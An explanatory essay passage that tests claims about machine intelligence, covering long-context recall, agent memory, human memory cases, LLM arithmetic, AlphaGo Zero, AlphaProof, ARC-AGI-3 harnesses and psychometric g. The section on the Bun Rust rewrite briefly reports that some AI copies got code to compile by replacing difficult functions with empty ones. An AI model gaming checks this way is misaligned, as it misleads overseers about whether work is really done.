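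People fabricate as well. *Cognitive and neural mechanisms underlying false memories*, a review of the psychology and neuroscience, describes human retrieval as a reconstruction. People attach real memories to the wrong time or place, and sometimes mistake things they imagined for things that happened. In this respect, a model's weights are more like human memory than like the databases Kurzweil had in mind.

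### The zero for storage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten abilities taken from research on human intelligence, each worth ten points. Three of these abilities concern memory. Both models scored 0 for long-term storage, although the total score rose from 27 for GPT-4 to 57 for GPT-5. Both scored 4 for retrieval, all of it for fluency, which is the speed at which a system produces ideas or words, such as uses for a pencil. Neither earned any of the four points for avoiding fabrication, which required a hallucination rate below 5% on a set of factual questions answered without search. For working memory, GPT-4 scored 2 and GPT-5 scored 4. Both got full marks for text, and the points GPT-5 missed were for sound, pictures and video.

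The storage tests resemble things that people do every week. An examiner gives the system a phone number, a 3,000-word story or a cipher with a made-up name. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the examiner starts a new session, with external tools off, and asks for the number, the plot or a message in that cipher. A language model with fixed weights and no outside store must fail, because the new session starts with an empty context window and the earlier session didn't change the weights. The score of zero therefore reflects how the models were built, and a much more capable model of the same design would also score zero.

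Hendrycks and colleagues call the usual remedies "capability contortions". Developers fill a huge context window with a whole codebase to make up for the lack of storage, and they attach a search tool to make up for unreliable retrieval. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the huge context window is expensive and will not scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated context, and that the search tool fetches facts but does not give the system a record of its own experience that it can keep updating. They suggest a module that continually adjusts the model's weights instead. In August 2026 their project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so evidence about newer models has to come from elsewhere.

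### Recall from long texts in 2026

Recall from the context window has improved a great deal. In the oldest common test, researchers hide one sentence in a long, irrelevant text and ask the model to retrieve it. *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of Brazilian models, reports that most current models score above 98%. The Sabiá-4 developers therefore switched to a harder test in which the model has to connect several related items scattered through a long conversation.

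OpenAI uses a test with eight such items. Simon Willison, a programmer who reviews new models on his weblog, reported that GPT-6 Astra, released by OpenAI in September 2026, scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of up to a million. These are OpenAI's own figures. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) provides some independent support for near-perfect recall. Its experiments used questions about drugs, each with only one right answer. Earlier research had found that models often overlooked information in the middle of a long text, but Claude showed no such weakness on texts that filled up to 97.5% of its context window.

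The improvement is uneven. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on documents of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All but one did worse on the longer documents, and the median model lost 10.4 percentage points. Most also invented more answers about people or things that were not in the documents. For Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model from 2024, the rate rose from 42% to 54%.

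Long windows also take a lot of computation, and methods that use less can make recall less exact. *FlashMemory-DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used a small program to select which parts of the text the model would use. On a test of recall from many places at once, accuracy dropped from 76% to 48%. *MSA* (2026) reports a more successful design, with answer quality falling by only 8.8% when the store grew from 16,000 to 100 million tokens. But in that test another model graded how good the answers were, so the result is weak evidence about word-for-word recall.

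A system with a complete record also has to use it. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) adapted a game in which a player opens boxes to find a hidden token. Each time the player finds it, the token moves to a box that has not held it before. People have to remember which boxes they can rule out. The models keep nothing between calls, so the researchers gave them the full list of earlier moves. Eleven people averaged 0.90 without such a list and 0.98 with it. Several models scored close to zero on the hardest version with pictures, even with the list.

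Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember information, while models struggle to manipulate the information they have. But the models' difficulty may be due as much to poor vision as to poor manipulation. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the pictures, and the best models matched or beat people on the text versions. Under either explanation, models sometimes made wrong moves despite having an exact record.

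### Memory between sessions

Developers now provide most storage between sessions through the harness, which saves notes about a session to a file or database, later finds those that seem relevant, and puts them in the context window. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) points out that long-context tests do not measure this cycle of writing and retrieving, since the model gets the whole text at once. Its own test scores what an agent, a model that acts through tools, does with its memory. If a customer has moved house, for example, the agent must send the parcel to the new address, not just state the address when asked.

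Such systems perform respectably, but well below the level of a database. The system in *RPMem* (2026) condenses what it learns about a user into a small learned memory and updates it from session to session. It averaged 86.5% over seven versions of the users' histories. In tests with five language models, it scored 6 to 20 percentage points higher than the better of two alternatives, which were giving the model no history and giving it the full history. A condensed memory can evidently be more useful than a complete record, perhaps because the full history includes preferences the user has since dropped.

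Other researchers want memory to do more than return facts. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) tests whether memory can make an agent an experienced user of a particular set of websites, with histories of more than 100 million tokens. *VitaBench* (2026) describes recent systems that learn when to store, compress or delete a memory, and notes that the standard benchmarks measure whether past information helps with a later task. Managing memory well in this way involves a lot of deliberate forgetting, which is very different from what Kurzweil meant by a machine's perfect memory.

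The alternative is continual learning, in which new experience changes the weights. Because those weights also hold the old knowledge, an update that improves performance on a new task can ruin performance on earlier ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys experiments in which models with 1 to 7 billion weights lost knowledge, reasoning ability and reading comprehension as researchers trained them on one set of instructions after another, and the larger models lost more.

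Forgetting has partial remedies. In one experiment, mixing a small amount of the original data into the new training text let a model with 10 billion weights learn the new material with almost no damage to the old. Some knowledge that seems forgotten can also be recovered, because the model has kept it but stopped applying it to the task. However, Hou and colleagues find that researchers have shifted their attention from the weights towards the harness, where memories and written procedures can accumulate without the risk of forgetting old material.

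The score of zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave for storage presumably still holds for any model with fixed weights and no outside store, but it is out of date for complete systems, which can carry a phone number or a preference into the next session. Their objection that outside stores are a poor substitute for learning is harder to dismiss, and its strength depends on what storage contributes to thinking.

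### People with extraordinary memories

The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied Solomon Shereshevsky for almost thirty years and described him in *The Mind of a Mnemonist* (1968). Shereshevsky could repeat long lists of words or numbers after hearing or seeing them once, and sometimes again fifteen years later. He turned each item into a vivid image and placed it along a street he knew. He explained his occasional omissions as failures to see an image, such as an egg he had once placed against a white wall and walked past without noticing.

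This memory did not help him find patterns. Luria gave him a table of numbers whose rows ran 1 2 3 4, then 2 3 4 5, then 3 4 5 6, and he memorised it as laboriously as any other table, without spotting the rule. He had trouble recognising faces because they changed with every expression. Stories were difficult too, since each word brought up an image that got in the way of the meaning. He was one very unusual man, so his case can't establish that exact recall generally interferes with pattern recognition. But it does show that a mind can have a great deal of exact recall without much benefit to its pattern recognition.

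People with highly superior autobiographical memory can say what they did on almost any date since childhood, without using Shereshevsky's techniques. Researchers have identified almost a hundred of them since 2006, and *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* (Talbot, Convertino and colleagues, 2024) reviews 20 studies. One young man was right about 98% of the details that researchers could check. The first woman studied called her memory "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting".

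The advantage is narrow. LePort, Stark and colleagues (2016, *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*) found that these people remembered no more events from the previous week than anyone else. They did much better than others after a month, a year and ten years, which suggests that they take in about as much as other people but forget less of it. In another experiment, an experimenter told them a story about her own life while chatting with them. They later remembered what they had said unusually well, but remembered her story no better than the comparison group did.

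They are also as prone to false memories as other people. In one common test, people study a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", and many later remember seeing "sleep", which was not on the list. People with superior memories make this mistake as often as others, and they had slightly more false memories after reading misleading accounts of events they had seen in photographs. Their intelligence was generally in the normal range, and studies found no difference in creative or critical thinking. The groups were small, and Talbot and colleagues warn that failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. Still, the studies would probably have detected an advantage in thinking as large as the advantage in memory.

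### H.M. and the need for storage

The opposite case is Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until his death in 2008. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes of his brain, including much of the hippocampus, to treat severe epilepsy. Afterwards he could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. His IQ was 104 before the operation and 112 two years after it.

The psychologist Brenda Milner once asked him to remember the number 584. He kept it in mind for fifteen minutes with a scheme: the digits add up to 17, taking away 8 leaves 9, and 9 splits into 5 and 4. Soon after his attention shifted, he forgot the number, the scheme and that he had been given a number at all. But when Milner had him trace a star he could see only in a mirror, he got better over three days, even though each day he thought the task was new. The operation had destroyed his ability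 to store new facts and events, but not his ability to learn some skills.

A language model with fixed weights is like H.M. in that it has a large body of knowledge up to a certain date and can reason about whatever is in its context window, which it loses at the end of the session. Its window is vastly larger than his working memory, but it cannot learn a skill as he did. A file of notes can record that the model traced a star yesterday, and may include advice on how to do it, but the weights that do the tracing do not change.

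H.M.'s scores show that a person can solve hard problems without storing anything new, as long as each problem fits into one sitting. IQ tests and most benchmarks consist of such problems, so a good score on them is little evidence of the ability to do longer work. H.M. could not have run a business or completed a research project, and he needed other people's care for the rest of his life. A scientist who forgot each experiment by the next morning would keep repeating the ones that failed. Agents make similar errors on long tasks. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) lists repeating failed actions, losing track of requirements and drifting away from earlier discoveries among the typical ones.

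Cumulative work requires a person to retain what matters and recall it when it is relevant, but that recall doesn't have to be exact. Scientists have long kept many of the exact details on paper. Charles Darwin filled notebooks on the origin of species for years before he published his theory. An AI agent can in principle use files in the same way.

### Whether outside memory counts

For memory, premise 1 holds for databases, and according to OpenAI's figures it now nearly holds for the context windows of the best language models. These models can pick out specified items from a million tokens of text after processing it once, which no person can do, and they also have broad pattern recognition. They are much closer to what Kurzweil described than GPT-4 was. The premise fails for what a model stores in its weights, because the model makes things up where its memory has gaps, although it remembers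 far more than any person does. The premise also fails for long-term storage, unless the outside store counts as part of the machine.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave a reason to count external records as part of a mind. In their example Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook of whatever he needs to know. When he wants to visit a museum he looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does the same job as Inga's memory. It is always with him, he can consult it easily and he trusts its contents. A model with a good harness comes close to meeting these conditions for addresses, preferences and similar facts.

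But Otto knows that he needs an address, whereas much of human memory works without a request. When a patient mentions night sweats, a doctor may suddenly think of a case from ten years ago. The chess master in Chase and Simon's experiment likewise recognises clusters without having to look for them. A beginner with a database of all 50,000 clusters would have to know which ones to look up, and someone who knew that would already have most of a master's skill. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) similarly argues that the quality of an agent's memory depends on whether the system can reconstruct and use the information as well as on whether it keeps it.

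Recall added from outside works much like a mind's own recall when the task makes clear what to look up. It works less well for experience whose relevance nobody has pointed out, because the model may never search for it. Some developers are trying to fix this with a second program that monitors an agent's work and supplies reminders unasked. If that works reliably, external recall of facts and events would differ little from a mind's own, though the agent would still have to read about a skill each time instead of having it.

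## Joining pattern recognition to calculation, search and speed

Premise 4 is easiest to test on arithmetic, because every answer is either right or wrong. The chips that run a language model multiply exactly, but GPT-5.2 answered 10,314 when Sato (2026) asked it for 127 × 82 in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*. The right answer is 10,414. GPT-5.2 was one of the best models of December 2025, and Sato notes that it could write code to simulate fluid flow.

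Sato had told the model to reply with only the number, and it correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126, almost 16,000 pairs. It made some mistakes with larger numbers, as a person who is good at mental arithmetic might. A pocket calculator doesn't make such mistakes, and premise 4 assumes that a machine will keep this reliability when it learns to recognise patterns.

### One product by three routes

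The school method for 127 × 82 starts with the units column, where 7 × 2 = 14, which gives 4 and carries 1. The tens column is 2 × 2 + 7 × 8 + 1 = 61, which gives 1 and carries 6. The hundreds column is 1 × 2 + 2 × 8 + 6 = 24, which gives 4 and carries 2, and the thousands column is 1 × 8 + 2 = 10. A model that predicts the answer directly writes it from the left, so it needs the result of all these carries before it has written any of them down. A person would get GPT-5.2's answer by carrying 5 instead of 6 into the hundreds, but we can't tell from the answer alone whether the model made that mistake.

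In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers, showing it only problems and answers. It got less than 1% right, and so did a network with six times as many layers. Both learned the digits near the ends of the answer but never the middle ones. The researchers then trained a network on examples with the steps written out, and removed the steps a few at a time until only problems and answers were left. This network answered directly with 100% accuracy. A network can therefore multiply exactly without writing out the steps, but ordinary training doesn't usually teach it how.

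Without the method, a model's wrong answers can look like estimates. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems. One of them, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56% right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, that digit was still correctly odd or even 93% of the time, compared with 44% for random guessing. Similar-sized models from Meta and Google lacked this pattern, perhaps because they got so few problems right (25% and 29%). All of these models are far weaker than the best ones of 2026, so the experiment is better evidence of how networks go wrong than of how often they do.

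Hofstadter guessed that an intelligent machine might be bad at arithmetic, and language models are when they work alone. The cause is probably more mundane than the distracting concepts he had in mind. The experiment by Bai and colleagues suggests that training by small corrections gets stuck before it finds the procedure.

The second route is to write out the steps: 127 × 2 = 254, 127 × 80 = 10,160, and 254 + 10,160 = 10,414. Each intermediate result goes into the context window, where the model can copy it. This makes the task much easier because each step of long multiplication involves only two digits and a carry, as *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) points out. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the answer still depends on the model doing every intermediate calculation correctly.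 If the model writes 244 instead of 254 and makes no other mistake, it gets 10,404.

Small risks of error add up over a long calculation. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write just the answer. In most mistakes, the model had either shifted one number sideways before adding or carried wrongly where a column added up to exactly 9 or 10. These two kinds of mistake accounted for 88% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 92% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 63% of those by GPT-5.

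The carrying errors behaved as if they were independent. If a model has a chance p of error at each borderline column, it gets n of them right with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 2%, a model adding two random 20-digit numbers, which have about four borderline columns, avoids a carrying error 92% of the time. With two 100-digit numbers, which have about 19, the figure drops to 68%. A calculator with enough digits would be equally reliable at both lengths.

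The third route is to have a program do the multiplication. The model writes "127 * 82" as code, the harness runs it, and the exact result appears in the context window. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code. Its remaining errors came from failing to use the tool or miscopying the result. Sato adds that a model may skip the calculator when the numbers are small, or to save time and space.

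A program calculates exactly with whatever input it receives, so if the customer ordered 28 boxes and the model types 82, the multiplication will be correct but the bill will be wrong. A model that wrongly subtracts Oliver's five small kiwis will get 185 with or without a calculator. The first claim in premise 4, that the machine keeps its old strengths, is therefore false for the network alone and nearly true for a network with tools. The network's judgement about when to calculate and what to calculate remains unreliable.

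### Search in AlphaGo Zero

Engineers can also build the combination into a system, so that the network always uses the exact part. The best-known early case is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind built in 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how its neural network recognised promising moves and its search program worked out where they led.

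The network takes in the board and produces a probability for each possible move and a value for the position, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Before each move in the training games, the program ran 1,600 short trials, which together took about 0.4 seconds. Each trial starts from the current position. At every turn, it adds a bonus to the average value the search has found so far after each possible move, then follows the move with the highest total. The bonus is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is how often the search has already tried it. When a trial reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search includes the result in the average for every move along the way.

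Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.5 and move B 0.4, and the bonus is exactly P/(1 + N). Untried moves have an average of 0, so A leads by 0.5 to 0.4 and gets the first trial. If the network values the resulting position at 0.2, A's total becomes 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45, and A gets the second trial too. That trial looks one move further and finds a reply that makes the game even, with a value of 0. A's average falls to 0.1 and its total to 0.27, so B gets the third trial. If that trial finds a value of 0.7, B's total rises to 0.9, and B gets most of the later trials unless their values are low. The program finally chooses its move according to how often it tried each one, so in this example the search leads it to B, although the network gave A the higher probability.

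The search also trained the network. After each game, the training procedure adjusted the weights to bring the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and its values closer to the game's result. The improved network then made the next search stronger. The program began with random moves and saw no human games. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

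DeepMind later trained a larger version for 40 days and measured how much search contributed. It used Elo ratings, in which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Using pattern recognition alone, the network always played the move it gave the highest probability and had a rating of 3,055. That was close to the 3,144 of an earlier AlphaGo that beat the European champion, a professional, in 2015. With search, the same network reached 5,185, far above the 3,739 of the version that beat Lee.

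The network was weakest where Go requires long, exact calculation. Ladders, for example, are sequences of forced moves that can run across the whole board. Beginners soon learn about them, but AlphaGo Zero learned to handle them much later in its training, which surprised Silver and colleagues.

### Proofs that a program can check

In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) applied a similar design to mathematics. Their system, AlphaProof, writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program at the core of Lean checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic.

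For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the prover is given a = 2m and b = 2n and has to find a whole number k for which a + b = 2k. Suppose the model first proposes k = m × n. Lean accepts this step and returns what is left to prove, that 2m + 2n = 2mn. This is false for most numbers, so no further step will complete the proof and the search has to return to an earlier point. The model then proposes k = m + n, which leaves 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). It cites the distributive law, which Lean accepts, and the proof is complete. If the model had cited a law that did not apply, Lean would have rejected the step immediately.

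According to Nature Asia, the developers automatically translated 80 million mathematical statements into Lean, and AlphaProof learned by trying to prove them. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and earned a score equivalent to a silver medal.

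AlphaGo Zero and AlphaProof both depend on a fast, exact test of success. The test has to be fast because learning by trial takes many attempts. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, and the winner of each followed from the rules of Go. An expert judging one game a minute without a break would have needed more than nine years.

The test has to be exact because most attempts fail. Suppose a model writes 10,000 proofs of a hard theorem and one is correct. A judge who wrongly accepts 1% of bad proofs will accept about 100 bad proofs as well as the correct one. Training on that judge's verdicts would mostly reward wrong proofs that look right. Lean can reject all the bad proofs, provided the statement in Lean means what the mathematician intended. A person usually has to check that, because Lean can't.

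By late 2026, AI systems were producing machine-checked proofs well beyond the level of school contests. Much of this work concerns the hundreds of problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left open. In January 2026, Harmonic's system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes this as the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI solved autonomously, with no earlier solution found in the literature. Whether it was the first is debatable, because Google DeepMind reported four autonomous solutions from December 2025.

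*LeanMarathon* (2026) started from two research papers whose proofs AI had helped to find. Its system translated all seven main theorems and their proofs into about 27,000 lines of Lean, with no gaps. In September, *Unit fractions with semiprime denominators* (2026) gave a proof of problem 306, which concerns sums of fractions such as 1/6 and 1/10. A human author directed the work, while AI assistants explored strategies, ran numerical experiments and wrote the Lean version. The author had the proof formalised because AI had helped to write it. Lean checked every step except one inequality of Ramanujan's, which the proof takes as given.

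Most of the recorded AI work on these problems is less independent than Aristotle's. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, counted the entries in a public register with data up to June 2026 and found that translating proofs into Lean, collaborating with people and searching the literature each had more entries than AI working alone. Even so, the combination Kurzweil predicted works well here. A model that recognises promising approaches can be wrong repeatedly without doing harm, because an exact program rejects its mistakes.

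### What a harness changed on ARC-AGI-3

In Go and in Lean, engineers decided in advance how the parts would work together. The ARC-AGI-3 test requires a model to work out more of this for itself. Its simple turn-based games come without instructions, so a player has to discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with a human baseline. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it.

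In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two headline scores for one model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because the model was run in two different harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses context management that OpenAI designed for Astra, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long ("compaction"). Each row of the following table gives the scores for one setting of how much the model reasons before it acts.

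| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's harness with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with maximum effort. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper. The best cost $18,817, while the run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098.

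Two months earlier, OpenAI had argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard harness was holding its models back. The harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest moves too. With retained reasoning and compaction, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, using a sixth of the output.

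Astra's weights and the games were the same under both harnesses, so the difference must come from how the system preserved the model's work. This matters for premise 4 because a model that can both recognise a situation and reason about it can't combine the two abilities over a long task if it loses each conclusion before it can build on it. People keep their thoughts between moves, so the Provider Adapter arguably makes the fairer comparison with people, while the Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% under the Standard harness, so Astra was a large improvement even without OpenAI's harness.

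The source of the extra points is less clear. The adapter changes both retained reasoning and compaction, and neither company's published scores separate their effects. ARC Prize also cannot read the reasoning that Astra retained. A nearly perfect score on these games does not imply a similar score on other long tasks. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic, with fixed goals and a narrow format, and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

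ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, that let it write and execute programs. The model built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat, predict where the patrols would go, and compare its predictions with what happened. This is much closer to Kurzweil's idea than AlphaGo Zero was, because the model itself identified what needed exact calculation and wrote the programs to do it. The human testers had no such tools, so this run is not a fair comparison with people.

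### Why fast signals do not mean fast work

Premise 1 also includes the claim that machines are faster, which Kurzweil supported with his ratio of at least three million to one for signal speed. If work sped up in proportion, a machine would finish a year's project in about ten seconds. But a language model writes one token at a time, each token requires a pass through the whole network, and the model may write thousands of tokens that lead nowhere. Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) reports that AlphaProof took several days of computation to reach its silver-medal score. Contestants have nine hours, so the machine was slower than the students on that task.

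A large software project in May 2026 went much better. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust, which prevents many kinds of memory error. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The computation would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices.

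Eleven days instead of a year is about 33 times faster, a large gain but far less than three million times. At its peak, the project ran about 64 copies of Claude at once. If all of them had worked throughout, they would have worked about 700 machine-days, compared with roughly 750 working days for three engineers over a year. The 700 figure is a rough upper limit because the copies were sometimes idle, but it suggests that much of the gain came from running many copies day and night, not from fast signals.

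Writing the code was a small part of the work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that it took about two days, and that none of the code ran at that point. Sumner's system then had to fix about 16,000 Rust compiler errors, and after that the failures in Bun's own tests. Ordinary bottlenecks also slowed the work. A single slow search command could freeze the machine's disk for minutes, and the machine crashed several times after running out of disk space.

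The copies also needed a lot of supervision. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, which produced a written guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on the other 1,445, then monitored the work for most of the 11 days. Early on, the copies undid each other's changes, so he banned the commands that caused this. Later, some of them got the code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, so he added a rule that reviewers should reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify. The reviewers were also copies of Claude, two for each piece of code. They saw only the changes and were told to assume the changes were wrong. Sumner read much of the code himself, checked that the tests were really running and made the final decision to accept the code.

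The project also had an unusually good test of success. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked on the new version without changes, and they made more than a million individual checks. The old code defined what the new code had to do. Even this test was not exact in Lean's sense, because the new version passed it with at least 19 faults, which Sumner says the team has fixed. Most of them came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, the kind of mistake one might expect from a very good pattern recogniser. For instance, an "assert" line in Zig always runs the code inside it, but the most similar Rust line, "debug_assert!", is left out of the finished program. One such line also updated a list of files, so the update silently stopped happening in the finished version of Bun.

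Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, and his estimate of a year for three engineers is untested. But the rewrite is public, and in July 2026 Willison independently found signs of it when he extracted the names of 563 Rust files from his copy of Claude Code. Claude Code is an Anthropic product that people use every day, so the rewrite was more than a demonstration.

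### When the strengths combine

Pattern recognition combines best with calculation, search and speed when the task already has an exact form, as a multiplication problem, a Go position or a computer program does. Many questions have to be simplified first. If a council is deciding whether to close a village school, for example, a model can estimate the number of pupils in ten years, and a calculator can multiply that by the cost per pupil without error. But if the estimate is 30% too high, the total will be 30% too high.

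The model must also recognise when it needs an exact method and give that method the right problem, unless engineers have made that choice in advance. On a long task, the system must keep results and the reasons for them where the model will use them, either by retaining the model's earlier reasoning or by retrieving notes from an outside store. If the system works by making many attempts, it needs a test that takes little time and compute and is very nearly exact. If only a person can judge an attempt, the machine will spend much of its time waiting.

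Anyone with a calculator can multiply 127 by 82 correctly, so a calculator puts a model ahead of people only if the model uses it faster, more often or with better judgement than they do. AlphaGo Zero could run 1,600 search simulations in under half a second, and Aristotle could have its proofs checked without waiting for a referee. For Go, formal proof and a growing part of programming, premise 4 is true of the model and its tools together. It remains unproven for work such as running a school, where testing a decision takes years and people disagree about the result.

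## One general ability or many: the evidence from people and from models

The combination argument treats abilities as separate parts, so engineers could add pattern recognition to a machine that already has recall and calculation. Evidence from mental testing seems to conflict with this view. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists have concluded that a single general ability underlies them all. If machines' abilities rose together in the same way, machines might reach human level at everything at about the same time.

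### Spearman's positive manifold

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in several subjects with their ability to tell musical notes apart, using correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores go together. A correlation of 1 means the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 means one score is no guide to the other, and −1 means one falls steadily as the other rises. Marks in Classics correlated with marks in French at 0.83, with marks in mathematics at 0.70, and even with the ability to tell notes apart at 0.66.

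People's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively with one another, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. It is among the most reliable findings in psychology. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation across a wide range of tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. They add that researchers have found the pattern in many human cultures and in dogs, orangutans and deer.

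A correlation of 0.5 allows many exceptions. Suppose a vocabulary test and a memory test both have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, like an IQ test. People who score 130 on vocabulary will average 115 on memory, and about one in eight of them will score below average on memory.

### From a table of scores to a general factor

Psychologists use factor analysis to summarise many correlations at once. The table below gives invented scores for five people on three tests, each with an average of 50.

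| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Shape puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Ben | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Carla | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| David | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Eva | 50 | 40 | 30 |

To correlate vocabulary with arithmetic, one multiplies each person's two distances from the average and adds up the products. Anna contributes 20 × 10, Ben 10 × 20 and Carla −20 × −20, while David and Eva contribute nothing because each scored exactly average on one test. The total is 800. The squared distances add up to 1,000 on each test, and 800 divided by 1,000 gives a correlation of 0.8. The same calculation gives a correlation of 0.6 between shape puzzles and each of the other two tests.

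Factor analysis then looks for a hidden quantity, called a factor, that would produce these correlations. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. If a single factor accounts for everything the tests have in common, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.89 for vocabulary, 0.89 for arithmetic and 0.67 for shape puzzles reproduce the correlations above, giving about 0.8 between vocabulary and arithmetic and about 0.6 between shape puzzles and each of the other two.

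The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance, or spread in scores, that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 80%, 80% and 45%, averaging 68%. The rest is specific to each test, and includes luck and skills that the other tests don't need. For example, Carla is average at shape puzzles but has the lowest score on both other tests. In real human data, according to Ilić and Gignac, the general factor, which psychologists call g, accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance.

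One factor can't always explain the correlations between tests. Suppose two word tests correlate at 0.8, two tests of picturing shapes also correlate at 0.8, and each word test correlates at 0.3 with each shape test. No set of loadings on one factor can produce both 0.8 and 0.3. The analyst needs one factor for words and another for shapes. These two factors correlate at about 0.4, and a general factor above them can account for that correlation.

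### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy

Psychologists have found such clusters many times. In 1993 the American psychologist John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 400 sets of test data. He arranged the abilities in three layers, with narrow skills such as spelling at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and g at the top. Later researchers combined his scheme with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn to form Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Its recent version has about 16 broad abilities, and Ilić and Gignac describe seven that psychologists study most.

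| Broad ability | What it covers | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | Completing a pattern of shapes |
| Comprehension-knowledge | Understanding what one's culture considers important | Defining words |
| Short-term memory | Holding information for up to about a minute | Repeating a string of digits |
| Visual processing | Analysing and mentally changing images | Rotating a shape in one's head |
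| Quantitative knowledge | Mathematical facts and procedures | Arithmetic problems |
| Processing speed | Doing simple mental operations quickly | Comparing two briefly shown lines |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | Questions about a passage |

Hendrycks and colleagues took the ten abilities on which GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 from this theory. Two of the machine strengths on Kurzweil's list, memory and speed, correspond fairly well to broad abilities in the theory. But pattern recognition involves fluid reasoning, visual processing and knowledge, so a scheme based on human test scores would split the single missing ability in premise 2 into several.

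### Why human abilities correlate

The general factor is calculated from correlations, but the calculation does not show what produces them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a real capacity that would explain the pattern. A share index summarises a stock market without moving share prices, and g might summarise a mind in the same way.

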